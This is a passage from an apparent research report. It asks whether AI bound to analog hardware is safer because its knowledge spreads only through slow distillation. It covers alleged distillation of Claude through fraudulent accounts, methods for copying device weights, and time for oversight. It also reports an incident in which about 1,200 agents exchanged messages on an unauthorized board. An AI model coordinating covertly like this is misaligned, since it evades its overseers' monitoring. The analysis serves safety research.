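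The choice of prompts also affects ordinary skills. *CAST* compares two sets of prompts. Under the 8-billion-weight teacher, the 4-billion-weight student scored 62.3 with the first set and 64.1 with the second, almost matching the 64.6 it had reached with the first set and the much larger teacher. The smaller student did worse with the second set (47.5, against 48.7). Its coding score rose only from 34.1 to 34.6 or 34.4, depending on the set, although its average over all six tests rose by two to four points.

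Stanton and colleagues tested whether students should train on the pictures that the teacher had learned from or on fresh ones. Fresh pictures gave higher fidelity, the teacher's own gave higher accuracy, and using both gave both benefits. The students of a hardware-bound teacher might have to train only on fresh material unless someone had recorded the teacher's experience.

### Outsiders who learn from commercial models

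When a company sells access to a chatbot but keeps its weights secret, outsiders are in much the same position as a hardware-bound student. They can ask questions and collect answers, but they cannot copy the model. If they could build comparable models this way, keeping the weights secret would protect much less than it seems to.

According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Anthropic's Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report, described in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot alone. Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers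 as its own, and trained on the exchanges, including Claude's written reasoning.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic can count exchanges on its servers, but it cannot observe what another company did with them. It claims only in general terms that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. That is plausible given the teaching ratio of 0.1 above, but it is not a measurement of how much any accused model gained.

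The 16 million exchanges are enough to matter, since they are 40 times the 400,000 prompts that brought Thinking Machines Lab's student to 60%. But the accused companies also have their own researchers, training data and reinforcement learning, all of which would have improved their models anyway. Some of the transfer may also be missing from the counts. Anthropic alleges that another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that American agencies have also made accusations, and notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the exchanges, and only the accused companies could do that.

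Even a good measurement might not show how much ability transferred. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that student models can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. A user comparing two chatbots may notice the similar style first.

The commercial cases also give the student advantages that hardware-bound AI lacks. The students are digital models, which engineers can train on many copies at once, and the teacher can answer thousands of people at the same time. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, a single device writing 100 tokens per second would need about five years to produce 16 million of them. At the Taalas chip's speed of 17,000 tokens per second, it would need about 11 days.

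### Exchanging outputs instead of weights

Devices can also learn from one another during training, which is closer to what digital copies do when they average their gradients. In codistillation, several networks train at the same time on different data, and each also learns to match the others' predictions. In federated distillation, devices keep their data private and exchange predictions on a shared set of examples.

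Sending outputs instead of weights saves more traffic for some kinds of output than for others. If two image classifiers exchange soft labels for 10,000 pictures in 100 classes, at 16 bits per probability, each sends 16 million bits, whatever its size. The weights of a classifier with a billion weights would take 16 billion bits, 1,000 times as many. For a language model of that size, the 20 most likely tokens at each of a million positions would take 660 million bits, so its weights would take only 24 times as many.

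Developers who want to combine several finished specialists into one model have to choose between these two ways of sharing. According to a blog post by the company VESSL AI, averaging the specialists' weights is unstable and does not reproduce their skills. Training on the specialists' written answers leads to the compounding errors of imitation learning, and teaching one subject after another makes the model forget the earlier ones. On-policy distillation avoids these problems and lets developers train the specialists in parallel. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used it on a large scale for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialized teachers giving the model feedback on individual tokens.

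This is consistent with the success of weight averaging in the DiLoCo experiments, where copies synchronized every few hundred steps and so never drifted far apart. Specialist models have trained separately for much longer. VESSL AI compared the quality of the merged models but did not weigh accuracy against the amount of data sent. Still, its work shows that digital developers sometimes choose the narrower channel even when they could average the weights. Hardware-bound devices would be at the smallest disadvantage in such cases, and at the largest where digital copies pool new experience every few minutes.

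### Students with noisy hardware

The students described so far ran on digital chips. An analog chip also introduces errors into the student's arithmetic. *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues, 2020) cites a small network whose accuracy fell from 91.7% to 76.7% when it was moved from digital hardware to an optical chip.

Zhou and colleagues simulated this problem by adding random errors to a network's weights every time it ran. They first trained a noise-free network, then trained a noisy student on that network's soft labels, at a temperature of 6, and the true answers. The table shows the student's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The noise-free teacher scored 74.9%. The noise level is the typical size of an error as a share of the range of weights in a layer.

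| Noise level | No retraining | Retraining with noise | Retraining with noise and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| 4% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| 6% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 67.5% |

The teacher helped at every noise level, and more as the noise grew. But at the highest level, training under noise recovered 19 points and the teacher added only 2.2, leaving the student 7.4 points below the noise-free network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to information about the input disappearing in the noisy layers. In their tests on a small network, extra layers made the loss worse and wider layers reduced it. In effect, noise limits a student's ability to learn, as small size does.

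Unlike in Hinton's proposal, the student in this experiment started with a copy of the teacher's weights. A student that had only the soft labels would presumably do worse. But the noise was also harder to deal with than the quirks Hinton has in mind, because a device can learn to compensate for a constant flaw but not for an error that changes at random each time.

A direct test would need two physical devices linked only by their outputs. None of the experiments described so far has that design. In *Noisy Machines*, the teacher was digital and the analog student was simulated, and the memristor array that used the Forward-Forward algorithm learned from labeled examples. These results therefore don't show how much one analog device could learn from another.

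An analog teacher would add errors of its own, since it might give a slightly different soft label each time it received the same picture. The method of Unceta and her co-authors assumes that the original always gives the same input the same label, which would not be true of such a teacher. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 answers for each picture would make them ten times smaller, but the teacher would have to do 100 times the work.

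## Whether a device's outputs are the only channel left

The safety argument starts from the claim that nobody can move the weights of a hardware-bound AI to another device. If that is true, one device can learn from another only through its behavior, with the losses that distillation brings. Owners would have good reasons to look for something better, and they could try at least four things:

1. Measure the settings of one device and write corrected ones to another.
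2. Build a digital surrogate, a digital model trained to behave like a particular analog device, and copy that.
3. Keep one copyable digital teacher that trains every device.
4. Tap the signals inside the devices and train the devices to exchange them.

### Reading one device and writing to another

In the earlier example, an engineer copied a setting of 0.50 from device A to device B, and it produced a weight of 0.60 on A but 0.45 on B. Suppose she instead measures the weight on A and adjusts B until B's weight is also 0.60. B's setting is then about 0.67, and she doesn't need to know why the components differ.

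Analog memory chips already store values in this way, using a procedure called program-and-verify. A controller sends an electrical pulse to a memory cell, measures the cell's conductance, and uses the result to choose the next pulse, repeating until the conductance is close enough to the target. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, estimates that a cell could hold about 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits, after allowing for noise and drift.

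Measured precision is lower. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, tested cells whose conductance depends on how much of a thin film is crystalline. They programmed 18 target values ten times each, to within 2%. When an array of 10 by 8 cells performed whole calculations, its effective precision was just over 5 bits, or about 32 levels. According to the paper, such systems usually reach 3 to 4 bits.

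One chip that *HARP* (2026) uses for calibration stores eight levels per cell and has a reading error of 0.73 of the gap between neighboring levels, so a single reading can easily land on the wrong level. But someone copying a device has to do it only once and can take the time to read each cell repeatedly. If the errors are random and independent, averaging 100 readings would reduce them to about 0.07 of a gap. Faults in the measuring circuit would not average out.

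Several working chips show that networks can tolerate imprecise weights. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, digitally trained image classifiers to tolerate noisy hardware and found no appreciable loss of accuracy after the transfer. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* describes a chip that holds a small language model with 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million cells, about four per weight. The chip's average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital original's. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, engineers stored a speech model's 45 million weights in more than 140 million cells without retraining the model for the hardware.

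Larger networks can fail badly if engineers write their weights to a device unchanged. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated this in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* for resistive memory arrays one day after programming, when the effective precision was about 4 bits.

| Model | Accuracy on digital hardware | Analog, weights unchanged | Analog, weights re-encoded |
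|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4 (language, 14 billion weights) | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

Much of the damage comes from a few unusually large weights, because all the weights in an array share one scale and the large ones confine the rest to a small part of it. Karfakis and Gupta therefore mix the weights in groups before writing them to the array. For example, 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and −4, which halves the largest value. A digital step after the analog calculation reverses the mixing. The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations and requires no retraining. It did not fully repair the damage in small language models, and nobody has confirmed the simulated results on a physical chip.

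All of these networks learned on digital machines, so the chips that run them are not hardware-bound in the strict sense. Their owners have the original file and can write it to another chip, or rewrite it when a chip's memory decays. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) tracked how stored values drifted in another type of memory for up to 60 days. Adjusting the reading voltage could correct most of the average drift, but a significant part of the drift was random and differed from cell to cell.

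A device that learned on its own hardware has no file of its weights, so engineers would have to read them from the device, which requires access to the inputs and outputs of each layer. An array with 512 rows and 512 columns holds 262,144 weights, but an engineer can read them all in 512 steps by sending a signal into one row at a time and measuring every column. Programmable chips usually provide this access because their arrays pass digital results to one another, but a maker who wanted to prevent copying could leave it out. A device with this access can be copied in practice, although each weight in the copy may be off by a few percent of the range.

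Copying a device's weights may not be enough to copy what it has learned, however. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the main sources of error as crosstalk between neighboring cells and voltage lost along the wires, neither of which appears in a list of conductances. The researchers included both effects in a digital model of the chip and retrained three small networks with it, restoring their accuracy to that of the ideal software versions. To copy a device that had learned to use such effects, an engineer would have to model them on both devices.

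### Copying a digital surrogate

Engineers already train networks for analog hardware in a surrogate, a simulation of the hardware, and then transfer the resulting settings to the device. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review of computing with light, notes that this works well when the simulation is accurate but that performance can drop when the real hardware differs from it.

One remedy is to train the network to tolerate the difference between a physical device and its surrogate. In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026), researchers sent the same sequence of input voltages to both and compared the outputs. They then added random noise of the same size as the difference to the surrogate during training. As a check, they replaced the surrogate in one layer of a trained network with the physical device and compared the errors.

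A surrogate's accuracy can vary a lot within one device. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compares equations for about 35,000 connections with measurements, using 200 inputs per connection. The median squared error was 1.58 × 10⁻⁶, but for a tenth of the connections it was at least 50 times larger. A surrogate that is good on average may therefore be poor in places that matter. At 200 measurements per connection, a device with a trillion connections would need 200 trillion measurements, which would take more than six years at a million per second. Engineers could run many in parallel, but only if they could access many connections at once.

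Alternatively, they can ignore the components and train a digital network on the whole device's outputs, which is ordinary distillation with a digital student. The student will not match the device perfectly, but five thousand copies of it would all be equally close to the original. If devices instead learned from one another in a chain, the error could grow with every step.

This kind of surrogate could reproduce a good part of what the uncopyable device can do, and it requires no special hardware, only outputs that people can record. But it would probably use more energy. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 processor for models that fit on them. A surrogate running on digital chips would give up this advantage, so owners might use it mainly as a backup or to teach new devices.

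A surrogate need not be very accurate to help with teaching. In physics-aware training, which Spall, Guo and Lvovsky describe in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), the signal runs forward through the real device, and a computer uses the surrogate only for the backward calculation. Flaws in the surrogate do less harm because the errors come from the device's actual outputs. This weakens Hinton's objection that backpropagation needs a good model of the chip, but each device still needs its own surrogate and a digital computer beside it while it learns.

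### One digital teacher for every device

Owners could also use digital copies to pool the devices' experience. Each device would record what it encountered, as text, pictures or actions, and send the records to a data center. Copies of a digital teacher would train on all the records and average their weight changes, as in any large training run. The teacher would then train the devices through its outputs, or engineers would write suitable weights to them.

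In the earlier calculation, 1,000 devices that sent one another their text each needed 1,000 seconds to process it all. A data center running 1,000 copies of the teacher would process the same text in about a second. At the teaching ratio of 0.1 estimated earlier, each device could learn the material from the teacher in about 100 seconds, though the saving could be much smaller. Each device's own learning would take up most of the remaining time, and writing the weights directly would remove that step.

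Current analog chips mostly depend on a digital original, and researchers have worked hard on the transfer from one to the other. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted existing language models to noisy analog hardware through further digital training, which took billions of tokens. Their models performed about as well as digital ones with weights rounded to 4 bits. Karfakis and Gupta compared methods under similar conditions and found that Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.4% unmodified, 45.5% with this further training, and 42.8% with their own method, which needs no further training. A digital teacher can also help. Zhou and colleagues used one to train noisy students, which tolerated up to about twice as much noise as the best earlier methods allowed.

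A device can keep learning after a trained network is transferred to it. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) simulates this by converting a digitally trained network to analog form, with random errors in the weights, and fine-tuning the analog version for a new task. Such a device starts as a rough copy of the original network, and what it then learns exists only on that device until its outputs convey it.

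Hardware with permanently fixed weights can still be made from a digital design. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analog processors that each run only one large model, partly because programmable arrays have been hard to scale. The largest arrays store about a million weights each, and chips that combine several hold fewer than 100 million, so a network with a trillion weights would need more than 10,000 chips. Owners could not reprogram the proposed processors, but a factory could make more of them from the same design.

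This arrangement needs no special hardware, only a common vocabulary or set of actions. Each device may be strictly uncopyable, since nobody reads its settings, but the system as a whole can be copied because the teacher's file contains nearly everything the devices have learned. If a device breaks, the owner loses only what it had learned since its last report. The owner also pays for digital training once and saves power each time a device is used.

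### Exchanging internal signals

Two networks could exchange more than their outputs if each could use the other's internal activity. Networks that learned separately arrange their knowledge differently, as P and Q did in the section on averaging. However, *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that their internal states are often related. A small trained layer can often connect part of one network to part of another.

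Another technique compares a network's activity for each input with its activity for a set of shared reference inputs. For inputs of 3 and 1, P's inner neurons produce 6 and 2, and Q's produce 2 and 6. For a reference input of 1 and 0, P's produce 2 and 0, and Q's produce 0 and 2. The two networks' patterns differ, but the cosine similarity between the input's pattern and the reference's, a measure of whether they have the same proportions, is 0.95 in both networks. For a second reference input of 0 and 1, it is 0.32 in both. If P sends these similarities instead of its raw activity, Q can interpret them without information about P's wiring.

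Researchers have gone furthest with language models. As a model reads, it stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache that it uses when writing later words. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) uses a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use and merge it with that model's own. The receiving model did about 3.1 to 5.4% better than when the models exchanged text, and answers arrived 2.5 times as fast on average.

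Caches with the same shape may not need translation. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) investigates direct transfer between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which both have 36 layers and caches of identical dimensions. Each token takes up 73,728 numbers in these caches, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits per number, around 70,000 times as many as the token itself. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that copies of one model can share caches directly but that different models generally need a trained alignment. Two devices with their own wiring would count as different models.

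According to *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), the Cache-to-Cache translator assumes that both models have read the same text, which is often untrue of models that work on different tasks. *Latent Cache Flow* therefore compresses the sender's whole cache into a message of fixed size. *Draft-KV* (2026) uses a translator of 1.05 million weights, 348 times smaller than Cache-to-Cache's, and checks whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. This matters because the translator's own trained weights could improve the receiver's answers even if the message were useless.

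If each of 1,000 devices needed a translator for every other device, the owner would have to train 999,000 translators. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that some researchers instead align all caches to one shared format. Each device would then need only one translator into the format and one out of it, or 2,000 in total. But the settings of an analog device drift, so its translators might need regular retraining.

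Sharing a cache also differs from sharing weights, because a cache holds the sender's processing of one text and using it leaves the receiver's weights unchanged. Repeated exchanges would therefore be like sharing very detailed notes. To gain a lasting skill, the receiver would have to train on the sender's internal signals. This could especially help hardware-bound students, because a target for each layer would make it easier to work out which weights to change. That is a conjecture, because the cache experiments used digital models and did not train the receiver's weights.

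This approach would require the maker to build in taps, which are points where instruments can measure signals between layers, and converters to digitize those signals. The weights would stay where they are, so the device would still count as non-copyable in the strict sense. But taps on both sides of every layer would give engineers the access they need to read the weights.

### Whether a device could resist copying

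Some online commenters expect that owners would soon find ways to copy supposedly mortal hardware. The LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, suggests scanning a chip with the kind of equipment engineers use to examine ordinary processors. A second AI would then convert the scan into settings for a new chip. The copy would not be exact, but distillation from the original could correct it, and the combination might work better than distillation alone.

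An experiment by Stanton and colleagues offers some support for this. They started the student from weights blended with the teacher's, which worked only when the teacher's share was large enough, so a rough copy may have to reach a certain quality before it helps.

A commenter on cannell's LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) listed several methods for copying what a device has learned. Engineers could build a few taps into the device and distill from the signals. They could distill the device once into a digital network and load that onto all later devices. Or they could change the input slightly, measure how the signals change, and reconstruct the weights one group at a time, starting at the lowest tap. The commenter guessed that solving the problem would take a few hundred researchers a few years. Another participant largely agreed that copying was a matter of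 speed and expense, but expected the cost to rise as designs became more brainlike. These are informal estimates, but three of the proposals closely match techniques that researchers already use on a small scale.

Hinton's best defense is that a device can learn to rely on quirks that nobody has measured. As the gears to ascension explains, if a system uses its own errors in normal operation, a copy of only its internal state will perform differently because it lacks many tiny details.

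Researchers have built small devices with some of these properties. *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) studies a network of resistors that adjust themselves by a local rule, without a digital model. Each resistor is nonlinear, meaning its resistance depends on the voltages around it, so one number per connection cannot fully describe the device. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) estimates that training such a network accurately through a digital model would require the model to be correct to about 0.1%, or about 1,000 distinct levels, compared with 32 in the best array above. The estimate concerns training, where small errors in the model can push the learning in the wrong direction. A copy that only has to perform about as well as the original might need much less precision.

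Another difficulty with the defense is that a device has to keep working while its components age and its temperature changes. If what it has learned depends on details of 0.1%, random drift of that size would ruin it. If it can tolerate such drift, it should also tolerate copying errors of the same size. There are two exceptions. Drift that affects all components equally can be undone with a single correction, but copying errors differ from one component to the next. And a device that keeps learning can repair the damage, though a slightly faulty copy could do the same if it had access to suitable data or to the original as a teacher.

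The defense is therefore strongest for a nonlinear device with no taps, no access to its layers and no digital original. None of the experiments above shows such a device at a useful scale. Even then, the defense protects only the device's exact settings. The device's owner could still record its answers and train a digital student on them, and anyone could copy that student freely.

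## Whether slower sharing makes hardware-bound AI safer

If a hardware-bound device is never copied, either because every attempt fails or because its owners never try, other devices can acquire its knowledge only by learning from it as students. The third step of the safety argument is that such narrow channels slow the pooling of knowledge. The size of the slowdown depends mainly on the teaching ratio, r. If r is 0.1, a student needs a tenth of the effort that its teacher spent learning from raw experience.

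### A model of collective learning

The following model was developed for this report. It assumes that hardware-bound devices, like Hinton's digital agents, each study different data. Each of N devices learns a different subject from raw experience, which takes time C. Each device then learns the other N − 1 subjects from the devices that know them, which takes rC per subject. One device working alone would need NC to learn all N subjects.

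time with teaching = C + (N − 1) × rC

speed-up = NC ÷ [C + (N − 1) × rC] = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

A single device would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to learn 1,000 subjects that take a month each. If 1,000 devices divide the subjects and r is 0.1, each device spends one month on its own subject and 99.9 months learning the rest from the others, a little over eight years in all. If r is 0.01, the total is about 11 months. Digital copies with ideal weight sharing would need only one month, because averaging their weights would give every copy all 1,000 subjects at once. The table shows how the speed-up changes with the number of devices.

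| Devices | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | Ideal weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 1 million |

The speed-up never exceeds 1/r, however many devices there are, because every student still has to study every subject itself. At r = 0.1, nine devices achieve half of that maximum. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which gives the speed-up from extra processors when a fraction r of a job cannot be divided among them.

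Teaching also takes far more total device time. At r = 0.1, the 1,000 devices together spend 100,900 device-months on learning, about 100 times as much as ideal digital copies. In the projections from the previous section, analog chips are 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as a digital processor for running a model. If the same saving applied to learning, teaching everything to every device would cancel most or all of it.

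The formula assumes that devices already know enough to understand their teachers. The pretraining experiments described earlier suggest that a teacher cannot replace long general training. Suppose each device first needs 100 months of general training that teaching cannot shorten. With r = 0.1, 1,000 devices would then take about 201 months, compared with 1,100 for one device alone, and the speed-up would fall from 9.9 to 5.5. Digital copies could pool the general training too.

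### Evidence on the teaching ratio

The figure of 0.1 comes from the Qwen3 Technical Report, in which a student needed about a tenth as many GPU hours with a teacher as with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference to how little a student learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning. A verdict of right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long the attempt, whereas a teacher can score every word. The teaching ratio should therefore be lowest for long tasks with rare feedback, and higher where the student's own experience is already informative.

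The value of r also depends on the method of teaching. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the reinforcement learning took about as much compute as reaching a similar score from a teacher's written answers. By that estimate, r is about 1 for a student that learns only from written answers, so teaching would hardly speed up the group. On-policy distillation took between a ninth and a thirtieth as much compute, which puts r between about 0.03 and 0.11. Given the weaknesses of that comparison, even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

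Codistillation, in which networks learn from one another while they train, comes closer to the situation in the model. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), Anil, Pereyra, Hinton and colleagues used it on a language model at the point where adding processors to ordinary gradient averaging no longer helped. Adding a second group of processors that trained its own network let them fit very large datasets about twice as fast. The networks did not need constant contact. A network's predictions change more slowly during training than its weights do, so predictions tens of thousands of updates old worked about as well as fresh ones.

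In those experiments, however, the machines exchanged copies of their weights and computed one another's predictions locally, which hardware-bound devices cannot do. As an alternative, Anil and colleagues suggest a server that passes on predictions. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues, 2020) tested exchanging predictions instead of weights. Two networks, each on eight processors, compared predictions while learning to classify photographs from ImageNet. The predictions for one photograph took up 32,000 bits, while a network's weights took up 800 million.

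The two networks reached about the same accuracy as one network trained by gradient averaging on all 16 processors (76.1%), in the same number of steps and with up to 1,000 times fewer bits sent between servers. Sodhani and colleagues achieved this only by gradually removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Matching another network already has a similar effect, and the two together lowered the networks' accuracy.

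With two devices, the model above gives a speed-up of 2 ÷ (1 + r), so a full doubling implies that r was close to zero. When Sodhani and colleagues used four networks instead of two and halved the number of steps again, accuracy fell sharply. That drop alone is consistent with the model, which gives four devices a speed-up of only 3.1 at r = 0.1. But even with the same number of steps, four networks were no more accurate than two on ImageNet, although they did somewhat better on a small translation task.

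Sodhani and colleagues conclude that extra networks help when they can learn different features of the data. Their networks were all trained on the same dataset and probably learned much the same things. Hardware-bound AIs that specialize in different subjects should have more to teach one another, so these tests may understate how much a group of them could gain.

Some subjects will also be easier to teach than others. Suppose r is 0.01 for 900 of the 1,000 subjects but 1 for the other 100, perhaps because they are physical skills that every robot has to practice with its own motors. The average is then 0.109, and the speed-up cannot exceed 9.2. Because of those 100 skills, the whole group would learn slightly more slowly than if r were 0.1 in every subject.

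### Specialists, recordings and imperfect averaging

The model's most important simplification is that every device has to learn everything. A group of specialists can draw on all 1,000 subjects after the first month if each device can ask the others questions. Hospitals and engineering firms are already organized this way. The 1/r ceiling does not apply to such a group, and the speed-up is close to 1,000 for any problem that specialists can solve separately.

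The ceiling matters again when a problem requires several subjects at once. If each device spends a second month learning ten more subjects at r = 0.1, it knows 11 subjects, which make 55 pairs. Together, the 1,000 devices cover at most 55,000 of the 499,500 pairs, or 11%, so for most pairs no device knows both subjects. Two devices that each know one of the subjects could still work together, but they would have to explain to each other whatever the problem requires. Digital copies that had pooled everything would each know both subjects.

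A teacher that addresses many students at once saves only on teaching, because each student must still do its own work. In its test of on-policy distillation, Thinking Machines Lab calculated that a teacher four times the student's size performed 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations and the student 8.2 × 10¹⁹. For devices of equal size, the teacher's share of the total would drop from about half to closer to a fifth. If students could somehow share that work, r would fall from 0.1 to 0.08 and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 12.5.

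Recorded lessons are easier to share. For 400,000 prompts, the teacher's written answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations and the student's training took 3.8 × 10²⁰. If 1,000 students learned from the same answers, the teacher's share of the compute per student would almost disappear. But on-policy distillation took about one-ninth as much compute per student as learning from recordings, even without counting the compute used to make the recordings.

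The column for ideal weight sharing overstates how much work digital copies can do. Anil and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they found it very hard to scale gradient averaging much beyond a hundred processors. Engineers have since gone far beyond that with larger models, but the returns still diminish. By the extrapolation from Epoch AI in the second section, a run on 10,000 separate nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralized one, so the nodes would do the work of about 1,700. That is still about 170 times the ceiling for hardware-bound devices at r = 0.1.

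### A slower rise in capability

If the dangerous abilities came from combining a thousand subjects in one system, slower sharing could make hardware-bound AI safer. Digital copies would pool those subjects in a month, too quickly for researchers to study weaker systems or for governments to write rules. Hardware-bound systems would take eight years, which would leave time for both.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) recommends restricting an AI's processing speed and storage so that it cannot think much faster than people or hold too much knowledge. It suggests a storage limit of about ten gigabytes, because a larger store could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia. According to the paper, such limits are not enough on their own, since the AI might improve its own hardware or buy computing power online. Hardware-bound AI would be less restricted, because a device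 that cannot share its knowledge quickly could still store an enormous amount of it.

A tenfold speed-up may also be dangerous in itself. A group would gain a year's worth of one device's experience in about five weeks, and a single device may already learn much faster than a person. At the speed of 1,000 tokens per second used earlier, a device could read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, in 17 minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours. Reading is not the same as learning, but a device that learned as much from each page as a person would learn 180 times faster.

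The ratio of 0.1 may also be too high for the knowledge that matters most, because it comes from a skill that students can practice on problems with known answers. Discoveries can take much longer to make than to pass on. Mathematicians worked towards calculus for generations, but a student can now learn the basics in a school year. If a discovery takes 1,000 months of work and a student can learn it in one month, r is 0.001, and the ceiling on the speed-up rises to 1,000. In such cases a narrow channel hardly slows the group, because making the discovery takes nearly all the time.

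People accumulated science, law and engineering through a channel of roughly 10 to 40 bits per second. This worked because many later students can learn from one written discovery, and because nobody has to know everything. A narrow channel therefore does not limit how much a group can eventually know. The human example is weaker evidence about speed, because the accumulation took thousands of years and few people could read for most of that time. Hardware-bound devices would start with the existing written record and could read it much faster than people can.

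How much the slower rise helps therefore depends on what makes an AI system dangerous. If the danger comes from broad knowledge held in one place, the slower rise could provide years of extra time. If a few specialists who consult one another are dangerous enough, or if the important knowledge is hard to find but easy to explain, it may help very little.

### Time to notice trouble

Slow teaching could also give people time to react when a device learns something dangerous. The ceiling of 1/r can't be used to estimate how much time, because it applies to the exchange of all subjects and a dangerous skill may be a single subject. Suppose one device learns such a skill in 30 days and r is 0.1, so teaching each student takes three days. If the first device taught the other 999 one after another, it would need about eight years. If every student then became a teacher, the number of skilled devices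 would double every three days, and all 1,000 would have the skill after ten rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or another 30 days.

Teaching from recordings might be about as fast. All 999 students could study the same lessons at once, and they would finish after 30 days even if r were 1 for this kind of teaching. The skill might become less reliable as it passes from device to device. In the experiments with chains of teachers, performance dropped a little with each additional link, and in the doubling scheme a device could be up to ten links from the original.

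A digital update takes only a moment, so a month would help an owner who is already monitoring the devices. It would not help anyone who learns of the problem from an accident, and it is too short for a government to respond with new rules. Slower sharing hardly matters for some skills, because one device that can design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even if the other 999 never learn how.

Digital copies currently have a safeguard that devices teaching one another might lack. The critic in OhmyNews points out that the company, rather than the AI itself, stores new weights and distributes them to other copies, so it can test the new version before any user receives it. Devices that taught one another while they worked would have no single release to test. The owner of 1,000 such devices would have to test each one, because each has its own weights, and repeat the tests as the devices kept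 learning.

An owner could let devices teach only at fixed times and test them before and after. That would keep the benefit of slow sharing, but the safeguard would be the schedule, which a company could also apply to digital copies.

### One update for every system

Copies of a digital model have the same weights, so they share the same faults. If an update makes the model give dangerous medical advice in rare cases, every copy will do so in those cases. Devices that learned separately would probably fail in different ways, and no single update could change them all at once.

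Suppose that an update installed on 1,000 digital copies has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and that each of 1,000 hardware-bound devices independently has a 1% chance of developing one. The expected number of faulty systems is ten in both cases. There is a 99% chance that none of the digital copies is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. At least one of the hardware-bound devices is almost certain to be faulty (99.996%), but it is practically impossible that all are.

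Hardware-bound AI makes it less likely that all systems fail together but more likely that at least one fails. Whether that is safer depends on the harm. If the systems control an electricity grid that can survive a few failures, independent faults are much safer than shared ones. If a single faulty system could cause a catastrophe, independent faults are much worse, because when 1,000 systems each have a separate 1% chance of failing, at least one failure is nearly certain.

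Slower sharing delays repairs as well as the spread of faults. A company that finds a fault in a digital model can return every copy to the previous version or distribute a corrected one. A hardware-bound device has no previous version to return to, so someone has to teach each faulty device the correction and check that it has learned it.

The independence may not last either. If all the devices learn from one digital teacher, as in one of the arrangements in the previous section, or from one set of recordings, a fault in that source can reach all of them. Training each device separately costs more, so owners would have good reason to use a common teacher, and the devices' mistakes would then become more alike.

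### Coordinating without sharing knowledge

Coordinating, or settling what each device will do, requires much less communication than sharing knowledge, which changes what a device can do. Two devices that can already write software need only a few sentences to agree on which of them will write which part. An instruction to begin at noon takes a few dozen bits. A channel too narrow to teach a subject in a month can still carry a plan in under a second.

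METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. These agents were digital systems, so the incident is not evidence about hardware-bound AI, but hardware-bound devices would also be able to exchange messages and files.

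Copies of one model have an advantage in coordinating that does not depend on how fast they can communicate. Two copies with the same weights, given the same input and no random choices, will produce the same answer apart from small differences in rounding. If each must pick one of 100 meeting places without contacting the other, both can pick the same one. Hardware-bound devices with different histories could not rely on this. Even students with the same design as their teacher often disagreed with it in the fidelity experiments described earlier. Hardware-bound devices would need to exchange messages to agree, and an owner could look for those messages.

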